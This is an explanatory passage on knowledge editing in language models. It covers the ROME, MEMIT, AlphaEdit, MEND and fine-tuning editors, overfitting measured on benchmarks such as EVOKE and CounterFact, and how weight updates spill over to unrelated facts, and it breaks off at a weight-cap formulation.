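# Overfitting and memory cost when a language model is fine-tuned to change a fact

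## What does it mean to edit a fact in a language model?

Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact in a trained language model while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A language model is a program that continues text, and it learns facts from its training text. Some of those facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK. Training a new model to correct one answer costs far too much. The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, which briefly continues the existing model's training on the new fact. Researchers long regarded fine-tuning as a weak baseline for knowledge editing because it tends to spoil other answers. It can also need several times as much memory as running the model.

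*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) provides a running example. The model starts with the fact that Bill Gates founded Microsoft, and the edit changes the founder to Steve Jobs. The new fact is false, as is normal in this research, because if the edited model answers "Steve Jobs", the answer must have come from the edit.

### How a model produces an answer

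A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed in ordinary use.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3-8B, a model that many editing experiments use). Inside the stack a token is a long vector of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and layer $l$ adds two things to it:

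$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}, \qquad m^{l} = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

Attention produces the term $a^{l}$, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) produces $m^{l}$ and processes each token separately. The MLP's input $x$ is a rescaled copy of the hidden state. The up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ maps $x$ to a longer vector, the function $\sigma$ shrinks some of that vector's entries, and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the result back to the original length. Many recent models add a third matrix for gating, which makes little difference here.

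Editing research focuses mostly on the down-projection. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat it as a key-value memory. The input vector is a key that encodes a subject, such as Microsoft, and the output vector is a value that encodes properties of that subject, such as who founded it.

### How training changes the answer

Papers on model editing represent a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Microsoft, founded by, Bill Gates). An edit replaces $o$ with the edit target $o^*$, in this case Steve Jobs. A prompt $p(s,r)$ puts the subject and relation into words and leaves the object for the model to supply. The order of subject and object matters. Meng, Bau and colleagues found that "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate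 edits.

To fine-tune on the edit, one needs a number that measures how far the model is from giving the new answer. This is the next-token loss, added up over the tokens of the answer:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P\big(o^*_t \mid p(s,r),\, o^*_{<t}\big)$$

The token "Steve" adds 4.6 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if the probability is 90%. For each weight, the gradient of $L$ gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every trainable weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

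Most experimenters use Adam, a refinement of this rule. For each weight it changes, Adam stores a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second to get the step, so a weight with a tiny but steady gradient moves about as far as a weight with a large one. These stored averages, called optimizer states, take up memory.

The loss above includes only Microsoft and Steve Jobs. It has no term for Amazon's founder or for arithmetic, so any change in the model's answers about them is a side effect.

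### Four measures of an edit

Researchers judge an edit by asking the edited model several kinds of question. Suppose the training prompt was "Who is the founder of Microsoft?"

| Measure | Test question | Answer that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the founder of Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
| Generalization | Who established Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
| Locality | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos, as before |
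| Capability | If 3 pens cost $2, what do 12 pens cost? | $8 |

The standard definitions of the first three come from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model's most probable answer to the training prompt is the edit target. Generalization is the same share over rephrasings. Locality is the share of questions outside the scope of the edit that the edited model answers exactly as the unedited one did. Other papers call these measures efficacy, paraphrase score and specificity. The measures trade off against each other. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) point out in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* that an unedited model has perfect locality but no reliability.

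Capability is a coarser check on whether the model still works. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compute it as average accuracy on five public tests, which cover exam questions, general-knowledge questions, sentiment, translation and school mathematics. Their main results include no locality score, whereas Gangadhar and Stratos reported locality but left general capabilities for later work. The two measures are not interchangeable, since a model might do arithmetic well and still name Steve Jobs as the founder of Amazon. Work from 2026, such as *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, uses all four measures.

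### ZsRE and CounterFact

Two datasets supply most of the test questions. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) began as a question-answering dataset. A typical edit makes the model answer "John Creasey" to the question "The artwork Gideon's Way was by who?" Each record also has a rephrased version of the question and a question about an unrelated fact, which tests locality.

Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact because they found ZsRE too easy. It has 21,919 records, and all the edits are false, for instance that the program TextEdit is a product of Nintendo. The locality prompts are about subjects closely related to the edited one, such as "Macintosh File System, a product of", where the answer should still be Apple. An edit usually counts as successful in CounterFact if the model gives the intended object a higher probability than the alternative, which is a looser standard than producing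 the intended answer.

One experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of neighbours matters. Meng, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, on one fact at a time. The locality score barely changed on ZsRE, from 24.2% before editing to 23.2% after, but fell from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact. The ZsRE questions cover such a wide range of facts that they rarely test ones close to those the edit damaged.

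The low starting score on ZsRE points to another weakness. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama-3-8B 2,000 of the benchmark's locality questions and had another model compare the replies with the reference answers. About 33% agreed. For the other two thirds, the test checks whether an edit preserved an answer that the model did not give before the edit.

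### Teacher forcing and free generation

An answer of several tokens can be scored with or without teacher forcing, and the choice changes the results a good deal. With teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens. This is a sensible way to train, but in use there is no correct answer to supply, so the model has to build on the tokens it has already generated. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) formally states the difference. Many editing papers nevertheless used teacher forcing during testing.

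Liu and colleagues use an example to show how teacher forcing can credit a failed edit. The edit target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but the edited model would have begun its answer with "Illinois". The scorer marks the first word wrong, then supplies "Massachusetts" and has the model predict what follows. Almost any language model will continue with "Institute of Technology", whether or not it has been edited, so the failed edit scores 75% if each word is one token. On the ZsRE questions that Llama-3-8B had answered wrongly before any editing, teacher forcing still marked 37.6% of the tokens correct.

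*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the reliability of edited models under teacher forcing and when they write freely. One of the editors tested was FT-M, a baseline that fine-tunes one layer's MLP on all the answer tokens and leaves the prompt out of the loss. On Llama-3-8B, FT-M's reliability was 100% in both conditions when the prompt was only the training question. When ordinary task instructions came before the question, its reliability was 93.7% under teacher forcing and 80.0% when the model wrote freely.

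Teacher forcing also hides what the model would write after the answer, because scoring stops at the length of the target. Edited models often fail to stop there; one answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. When Yang, Sun and colleagues let FT-M's output run to a natural end, with task instructions and another language model as judge, its reliability fell from 75.1% to 52.8%. Their headline figure, a drop from about 96% to 38.5% averaged over six editors, combines four changes (instructions in the prompt, free generation, natural stopping and a stricter judge), so teacher forcing accounts for only part of the drop.

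### One edit or thousands

Early papers usually tested single editing, in which researchers make one edit, question the model, and restore the original weights before the next edit. Batch editing makes many edits at once. In sequential editing, edits are made one after another or in small groups, each starting from the weights left by the last. This is closest to how someone would maintain a real model, and it is much harder. Under the stricter scoring of Yang, Sun and colleagues, FT-M's reliability on Llama-3-8B was 56.0% for single edits and 22.9% after 1,000 sequential edits.

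### The rivals of fine-tuning

Locate-then-edit methods first look for the part of the model that holds a fact, then calculate a change to that part's weights directly. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all work this way, and all three change the weights of down-projections.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), developed by Meng, Bau and colleagues, edits one fact at a time. To find where the model stores facts, they scrambled the subject's name inside the model, then restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token had a particularly strong effect. ROME takes the key $k_*$ for the subject at one such layer (layer 6 in GPT-J by default, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023)) and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model output "Steve Jobs". It then changes the weights to $\hat W = W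 + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, where $\Lambda$ is a vector chosen so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$, and $C$ summarizes the keys of ordinary text so that the change disturbs them as little as possible.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends this to thousands of facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). For each layer, it solves a least-squares problem that balances the error on the new facts against the error on old associations, which it estimates from a sample of text. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the training prompts.

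Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a constraint, mainly to improve sequential editing. They collect keys $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and remove from the weight change $\Delta$ every direction that those keys use significantly. If $P$ is this projection, then $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, so the layer's output for those keys stays the same. This protects only what the sample covers. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, came close to the original scores for reliability, generalization and locality, but not to those for the fluency and consistency of the edited models' text. After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, Llama-3-8B's locality score fell from 89.5% to 67.9% in the original tests and to 69.0% in the reproduction. Suresh and Hariharan also found that performance held up to 3,000 edits and declined after about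 5,000, and that the method's advantage was uneven on newer models.

Learned editors are separate networks trained in advance to produce the weight changes. The best-known, MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, uses small networks to turn the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning into a more targeted update. This is practical because the gradient of a weight matrix for a single token is the product of two vectors, so the networks process only those vectors, not the millions of entries in the matrix. They are trained on practice edits, with a loss that rewards the new answer on rephrasings and penalizes any shift on unrelated questions. Learned editors therefore need a set of practice edits and a training run before the first real edit.

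### What "fine-tuning" means in these papers

In editing papers, "fine-tuning" usually means something narrower than full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. Meng, Bau and colleagues use "FT" to mean training one layer with Adam. Gangadhar and Stratos mostly use LoRA for their "standard fine-tuning", which freezes the original weight matrices and trains small added ones. They also ran versions that trained one layer, three layers or the whole model. Yang, Tang and colleagues tried full fine-tuning but left it out of their comparison because it did badly, so their favourable results are for layer-selective fine-tuning.

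Papers appear to use the label "FT-L" for different methods. It normally refers to a baseline that trains one layer and caps how far each weight may move. When Meng, Bau and colleagues tested this baseline on GPT-J with the CounterFact dataset, it scored 47.9% on generalization and 78.6% on locality. Yao and colleagues reported 97.5% and 1.0% for an "FT-L" on the same model and dataset. They describe theirs as fine-tuning at the layers that ROME identified and don't mention a cap. Its scores are similar to those Meng, Bau and colleagues reported for the uncapped version (96.6% and 10.3%). The two papers also score locality differently, which may explain some of the gap. A score for "fine-tuning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights the experimenters trained and what limits they set.

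## Why does a model trained on one fact give the new answer to the wrong questions?

A single training example doesn't show which part of the prompt matters. "Who is the founder of Microsoft?" contains a company, a relation and the form of a question. If the new answer is "Steve Jobs", a model that gives it to every question about founders has just as low a loss as one that has learned the intended fact. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2021 that fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit even with a limit on how far the weights move. Continuing to train on the original training data alongside the new example improved locality, but the edits still generalized poorly.

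Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. The edit data contain only the training prompt, so a model can fit them perfectly whatever it answers to other prompts. Infinitely many models fit the edit but give different answers to every other prompt. Which one training produces depends on the starting weights, which weights may change, and settings such as the learning rate.

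### An example with three features

Suppose the model's score for the answer "Steve Jobs" is a weighted sum of three features of the prompt:

$$s = w_1\,x_{\text{Microsoft}} + w_2\,x_{\text{founder}} + w_3\,x_{\text{question}}$$

Each $x$ is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if absent. The weights start at zero, and "Steve Jobs" has to gain 9 points to overtake "Bill Gates". All three features are present in the training prompt, so all three weights have the same gradient and each step of gradient descent raises them equally. The score reaches 9 when each weight is 3.

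| Question | Features present | Gain for "Steve Jobs" |
|---|---|---|
| Who founded Microsoft? | Microsoft, founder, question | 9 |
| Who founded Amazon? | founder, question | 6 |
| Where is Microsoft based? | Microsoft, question | 6 |
| What is the capital of France? | question | 3 |

If "Jeff Bezos" led "Steve Jobs" by 5 points before the edit, the model now names Steve Jobs as the founder of Amazon. This is overfitting to the edit, in which the model gives the edit target to questions that share words or subject matter with the edit but have another answer. Weights of 9, 0 and 0 would fit the training prompt equally well without changing the answer about Amazon, but they would add 9 points to "Steve Jobs" on every question about Microsoft. A real model has far more features and can represent the combination "Microsoft and founder" separately, but with only one example, nothing makes gradient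 descent put the whole change there.

Ordinary fine-tuning also continues past 9 points. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *KLOD* that the gradient of the loss with respect to the target token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. At 90%, the upward push is still a tenth of its maximum, and it never quite reaches zero. Extra training steps therefore keep raising the edit target's score after the edit has succeeded, and in the example they would keep raising it for Amazon too.

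### Measuring overfitting with EVOKE

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark in 2024, EVOKE, to measure this. It contains 1,489 false edits. Two of its six tasks test reliability and generalization, and the other four ask questions to which the edit target is the wrong answer:

| Task | Example | Right answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Steve Jobs's college | 822 |
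| Prefix distraction | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | 10,310 |
| Subject specificity | When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 | 458 |
| Relation specificity | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | 10,310 |

Three of the five measures are the average probabilities of the edit target, the right answer, and the answer that was right before the edit. The other two compare these probabilities. The Editing Overfit Score is the share of questions for which the right answer is more probable than the edit target, so a higher score is better, despite the name. The Answer Modify Score is the share for which the right answer is more probable than the old one. Zhang and colleagues also use the Answer Modify Score to measure reliability and generalization, which is the same loose standard as in CounterFact.

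Their main tests used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights. The first four columns below show the average probability that GPT-J gave to the edit target. This probability should be close to zero. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | Multi-hop | Prefix distraction | Same subject | Same relation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 4.60 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 15.47 |
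| Fine-tuning | 42.51 | 77.43 | 37.5 | 56.46 | 97.73 |
| FT-L | 3.28 | 7.05 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 45.44 |
| MEND | 3.94 | 36.31 | 12.09 | 13.33 | 54.17 |
| ROME | 41.03 | 26.13 | 54.15 | 2.51 | 99.27 |
| MEMIT | 25.80 | 18.30 | 33.45 | 0.95 | 95.23 |

After fine-tuning without a weight limit, the model was more likely than not to give the edit target when asked the same question about another subject. The right answer was more probable than the edit target on only 9.74% of these questions, down from 84.28% before editing. On multi-hop questions, this share fell from 94.16% to 25.55%. For questions about the same subject, the paper reports 61.5%, which looks like a misprint because the right answer had an average probability of 0.38% and the edit target 37.5%.

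FT-L, which caps how far each weight can move, scores much better in the earlier columns, but the last column shows that the old answer was still more probable than the new one on more than half of the rephrased questions. Zhang and colleagues discount FT-L's good scores because a model that has hardly learned an edit has little to overfit.

ROME and MEMIT overfit almost entirely to the subject. They write the new value at a key that encodes the subject, so any question about Microsoft is likely to retrieve it, but a question about Amazon produces a different key. In the three-feature example, this corresponds to weights of 9, 0 and 0. Ordinary fine-tuning fits the whole prompt to the answer and overfits to both the subject and the relation.

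In the multi-hop tests, the edited models could also make some use of the new fact. ROME raised the average probability of the right answer from 5.20% to 17.96%, and fine-tuning raised it to 8.91%, but the probability of the edit target itself rose much further. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) measured how many right answers are lost this way. GPT-J, edited with ROME at layer 5, answered 85 two-step questions correctly, and 121 once the researchers removed the interference from the answer to the first step. The interference had therefore prevented 29.8% of the possible right answers, compared with 3.2% without an edit.

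Some of the overfitting to the subject seems to happen through attention. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) recorded the attention weights of an unedited model and put them into the edited one while it answered the same questions. Doing this in ten consecutive layers cut the probability of the new answer by 54.0% on one locality task and by 89.6% on another. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests that ROME and MEMIT may work largely by drawing excess attention, and that the original fact remains in the model.

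### Do newer models overfit less?

The GPT-J results are from an old model, but the pattern has lasted. Zhang and colleagues found it again in Llama-2-7B, where fine-tuning raised the edit target's average probability on same-relation questions from 1.18% to 23.12%. In 2026 Ye and colleagues ran EVOKE on newer models and reported how often the edit target was more probable than the right answer:

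| Model and editor | Same subject | Same relation | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 2.18% | 10.44% | 6.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 88.21% | 92.22% | 71.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROME | 57.42% | 15.50% | 32.60% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, unedited | 6.33% | 13.79% | 5.47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 91.70% | 93.11% | 66.91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ROME | 67.25% | 18.35% | 30.17% |

Fine-tuned Mistral-7B did even worse, with rates of 94% or more on all three tasks. So a more capable starting model doesn't protect against overfitting from simple fine-tuning.

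The form of the question matters, at least for multi-hop reasoning. EVOKE measures the probability of an immediate answer. Ye and colleagues also put the multi-hop questions to the edited models as ordinary chat messages, let them write freely, and had another model score the replies from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact. The unedited Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.4, the fine-tuned version 49.6 and the ROME version 65.8. The ROME version worked through the steps in order in 81.3% of its correct replies. A model that first writes down who founded Microsoft can then treat the founder's college as a separate question, so the edit only has to supply the first step.

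This is more encouraging for ROME than for fine-tuning. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B scored only 17.8 and 16.6 in the chat test, compared with 55.0 and 64.6 with ROME. The test also covered only multi-hop questions, and reasoning in steps is unlikely to help with a one-step question like "Who is the founder of Amazon?"

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) used 1,320 varied texts and found that a newly learned fact often surfaced in unrelated contexts. The probability that the model gave to a key word before training predicted how much the fact would spread. The three-feature example suggests that an unlikely answer spreads more because it has to gain more points, so it also gains more on the other questions. Two remedies, one that changes the training text and one that discards part of the weight update, reduced the effect by 50–95%.

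### Which general remedies work?

Zhang and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting. They used fine-tuning to test weight limits and MEMIT to test the others, so most of these results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

Gradually loosening FT-L's cap on weight changes improved reliability and generalization, but it also increased overfitting, which was already pronounced by the time generalization reached a satisfactory level. The three-feature example shows why a cap might fail in this way, since it shrinks the wanted and unwanted changes in the same proportion. A limit of 2 per weight holds Amazon's gain to 4, but it also holds Microsoft's gain to 6, short of the 9 that the edit needs.

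Editing many facts in one batch made little difference, and scores on most tasks fell slightly as the batch grew. A larger batch has more examples in total but still very few for each fact.

MEMIT normally optimizes its edit on the original statement and five copies with random text in front. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the copies with five paraphrases, such as "Microsoft was established by" followed by the new founder, generalization improved but scores fell on all four overfitting tasks. Every paraphrase still pairs the same subject and relation with the same answer, which may strengthen the association that causes overfitting.

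The most successful of these remedies was adding five true facts about the same subject, for example, that Microsoft has its headquarters in Redmond. This improved results on all four overfitting tasks. Some of the improvement on subject specificity is to be expected, because Zhang and colleagues designed the added facts to resemble that task's test questions, so the improvements on the other three tasks are stronger evidence that the remedy works.

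MEMIT hardly overfits to the relation to begin with, so it can do well with extra examples about the subject alone. Fine-tuning probably also needs examples that share the relation. Suppose the three-feature model also has to leave the score unchanged for "Where is Microsoft based?" Gradient descent from zero now ends at weights of 0, 9 and 0, and Amazon's gain rises from 6 to 9, so the model overfits to the relation instead of the subject. Adding an Amazon example too gives weights of 9, 9 and −9, which leave the scores for both extra questions unchanged.

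### Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, based on the observation that a language model can often use a new fact sensibly if the fact is in the prompt. Their method, Learn the Inference (LTI), makes the edited model's internal processing resemble that of an unedited model with the fact in its prompt.

The procedure begins by giving the unedited model the sentence "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the training prompt. It records the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer (layer 15 in GPT-J) and the probabilities for the next token. The editor then looks for a change that reproduces both when the model sees the training prompt alone. With ROME, the quantity to minimize is

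$$L = \lambda L_{\text{subject}} + \beta L_{\text{output}} + \alpha L_{\text{new}}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual loss on the edit target. The other two terms use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $L_{\text{subject}}$ compares the hidden states and $L_{\text{output}}$ compares the next-token probabilities. The second comparison matters because an unedited model that has read the fact doesn't become absurdly certain of "Steve Jobs", so the edited model has less reason to.

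| GPT-J | ROME | ROME with LTI | MEMIT | MEMIT with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit target's probability, multi-hop | 41.03% | 11.12% | 25.80% | 16.35% |
| Right answer beats edit target, multi-hop | 34.91% | 69.83% | 50.49% | 61.44% |
| Right answer beats edit target, same subject | 6.77% | 28.38% | 17.69% | 29.91% |
| Generalization | 99.27% | 96.27% | 95.23% | 91.03% |

These large improvements come with a small loss of generalization, but much of the problem remains. Before any edit, the right answer was more probable than the edit target on 80.35% of same-subject questions. On multi-hop questions, the average probability of the right answer fell slightly with LTI, from 17.96% to 17.17% for ROME, so the improvement came from making the edit target less probable. When Zhang and colleagues removed the output term, ROME with LTI did about as badly as plain ROME. Removing the subject term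 worsened the results less.

LTI depends on the unedited model answering as if a false statement in its prompt were true, and it suits facts in subject–relation–object form. Zhang and colleagues say it could be combined with fine-tuning, but they tested it only with ROME and MEMIT.

Ye and colleagues later got better results with a much simpler change, which was to lower MEMIT's learning rate. ROME and MEMIT search for the new hidden vector by gradient descent, usually with a learning rate of 0.5. Such large steps produce vectors far longer than the model's normal ones, and the usual fix of rescaling them afterwards doesn't bring them back into the normal range. With the learning rate lowered to 0.01 and nothing else changed, MEMIT beat MEMIT with LTI on every measure they compared on Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the overfitting that researchers had attributed to the editing method therefore came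 from the inherited learning rate.

### Overfitting within a single answer

When an answer has several tokens, fine-tuning can overfit some of them before the model has learned the others. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that makes "Donald Trump" the president of the United States. The model already gives "Trump" a high probability after "Donald", so only the first token needs much training. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of both tokens, so "Trump" overfits while the model is still learning "Donald".

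They also tracked the loss step by step while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on single facts with LoRA. The loss on rephrased questions kept falling. On questions that require reasoning from the new fact, such as who the first lady is, the loss fell at first but then rose well above its starting value, so the edited model ended up worse at these questions than it was before the edit.

Their remedy, OVERTONE, gives each token its own training target:

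$$\pi_{\text{tar}} = \lambda\,\delta_{y} + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{flt}}$$

Here $\delta_y$ puts all the probability on the correct token $y$, and $\pi_{\text{flt}}$ is the model's current prediction with the very unlikely tokens removed. If the correct token isn't the most probable one in this mixture, as often happens early in training, OVERTONE uses $\delta_y$ alone. Training on a token stops once the model's prediction is close enough to the target.

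On single ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, OVERTONE raised FT-M's locality from 79.4% to 94.8% and its score on reasoning questions from 40.4% to 48.6%. It improved LoRA more, raising locality from 38.9% to 93.1% and reasoning from 26.6% to 51.6%. Reliability stayed at 100% in both cases. Much of the improvement came from the stopping rule. For LoRA on Llama-2-7B, locality was 30.4% with ordinary training, 41.1% with the softened targets but no stopping, and 87.2% with the full method.

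Liu, Dong and colleagues also reported improvements over sequences of up to 100 edits, but the benefit appears to fade with many more edits. Jeong and colleagues reimplemented OVERTONE and used it to make 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, training one layer with repeated passes over all the edits. On CounterFact, locality was 1.83% with OVERTONE and 1.87% with the ordinary loss. On ZsRE, the figures were 51.00% and 51.24%.

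The KLOD method stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 85%. On CounterFact, this rule alone raised locality to only 2.02%. Adding penalties for changing the model's other predictions, both for the tokens in the prompt and for the alternatives to the correct answer, raised it to 44.75%. Stopping early seems to help most when training repeats a single example. With thousands of edits, limiting the probability of each new answer isn't enough.

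### UnderEdit and OverEdit

An edit can change too little or too much. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) call these failures UnderEdit and OverEdit in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*. In their example, an edit changes the maker of the iPad from Apple to Honda. UnderEdit means the model still answers "Apple" for the iPad, while OverEdit means it now answers "Honda" for the iPhone 11 too. They studied ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, but did not test fine-tuning.

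Baghel and colleagues suspected that UnderEdit arises because one weight change often falls short of producing the target hidden state, so they repeated the edit until the result was close. In the most extreme case, which used PMET to make 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, reliability rose from 21.7% after one round to 99.3% after ten, while locality fell from 91.7% to 75.3%. Repeating the edit nearly eliminated UnderEdit but made OverEdit worse, as we would expect from the three-feature example.

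To counter OverEdit, researchers added one neighbouring fact to the loss, such as Apple making the iPhone 11. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, this raised locality from 52% to 86% and lowered generalization from 38% to 36%. On GPT-J, locality rose from 63% to 81% and generalization fell from 79% to 75%. The tests only used neighbouring facts with the same relation as the edit, so the results don't show whether the model also started answering "Honda" to other questions about the iPad.

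The method also failed badly once, when Baghel and colleagues used it with PMET on Llama-2-7B. Locality fell from 70% to 26% and reliability from 96% to 62%. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose from 31 to 1,414. They suspect that something in Llama-2's training makes it less stable under repeated editing, but they did not identify the cause.

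## Why does changing one fact damage others, and do limits on weight change prevent it?

A language model uses many of the same weights to name the founder of Microsoft, the founder of Amazon and the capital of France. Changing those weights to alter one answer also shifts the scores that determine the others. For a single layer, a short calculation gives the size of this side effect.

### How one training step reaches other facts

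Take a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, as a down-projection does. The training prompt gives the layer an input vector $u$, and the layer outputs $Wu$. Let $d$ be the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $u_j$ and adds the result to output $i$, so its gradient is $d_i u_j$. One step of gradient descent therefore changes the matrix to

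$$W' = W - \eta\, d\,u^{\top}$$

Another question gives the layer a different input, $v$. After the step, the output for that question has shifted by

$$W'v - Wv = -\eta\,(u \cdot v)\,d$$

The shift points in the same direction as the one for the edited fact, and its size is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs, $u \cdot v$. The output for the other question therefore doesn't change when $u \cdot v = 0$, and it shifts almost as far as the output for the edited fact when $v$ is close to $u$.

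Suppose the layer has three inputs and two outputs, the scores for "Steve Jobs" and "Bill Gates". The model gives "Bill Gates" a probability close to 1, so $d = (-1, 1)$. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Question | Input | Dot product with $u$ | Change in the "Steve Jobs" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Microsoft? (the edit) | (3, 1, 0.01) | 10.00 | +1.00 |
| Who founded Amazon? | (2, 2, 0) | 8.00 | +0.80 |
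| What is the capital of France? | (0, 1, 4) | 1.04 | +0.10 |

The three-feature example follows the same rule, with gains of 9, 6 and 3 points for dot products of 3, 2 and 1. This is why Meng, Bau and colleagues expected CounterFact's locality questions, whose subjects lie close to the edited one inside the model, to be sensitive.

For a whole network, one small step changes another answer's score by $-\eta$ times the dot product of the gradients of the edit loss and of that score, taken over all trainable weights. Freezing most of the weights removes their terms from this sum, but the remaining terms can still cause considerable damage.

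### Why Adam spreads the change

Adam alters this calculation. At the first step, its two running averages contain only the current gradient $g$ and its square. After Adam corrects for their starting at zero, the step is

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}} = -\eta\,\text{sign}(g)$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is.

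In the example, all three weights behind "Steve Jobs" now rise by $\eta$, so the score rises by $4.01\eta$ for Microsoft, $4\eta$ for Amazon and $5\eta$ for France. The score rises more for the distant France question than for the edited Microsoft one because Adam changes the third weight as much as the others, even though the Microsoft prompt barely uses it. Such small inputs are common in real models because smooth versions of the function $\sigma$ rarely output exactly zero. The effect is strongest at the first step, because in later steps gradients that keep changing sign partly cancel in the running average. Weights with steady gradients still change by nearly $\eta$ per step.

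### Changing 32 facts in BERT

*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) gave early evidence of how severe the damage to other facts can be. The experiments mainly used BERT-Base, a model that fills in blanks in sentences and has 110 million weights and 12 transformer layers, or blocks. The main dataset, T-REx, holds 34,039 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers changed 32 of these by replacing the answer with another of the same kind, such as London in place of Sydney as the birthplace of the dancer Natalie Lowe. The test sentences were worded differently from the training sentences, so the score on changed facts measures generalization.

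They first trained one block at a time without limiting weight change. One starting model was ordinary BERT-Base, which got 28.85% of all the facts right. The other, which had already been trained further on T-REx, got 50.50% right.

| Block trained | Ordinary BERT: changed facts | Ordinary BERT: unchanged facts | T-REx-trained: changed facts | T-REx-trained: unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
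| 0 (first) | 75.00% | 0.30% | 77.50% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 66.25% | 0.83% | 77.50% | 15.09% |
| 11 (last) | 67.50% | 0.49% | 82.50% | 1.12% |

Changing fewer than one fact in a thousand wiped out nearly all the others, even though eleven of the twelve blocks stayed frozen. The damage went far beyond facts closely related to the edited ones.

### Capping how far each weight can move

Ideally, one would minimize the loss on the new facts on condition that the loss on all the unchanged facts hardly rises. Checking that condition during training is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a condition on the weights. If the model stays close to its starting weights $\theta_0$, its other answers should stay close too:

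$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_M} L(x;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

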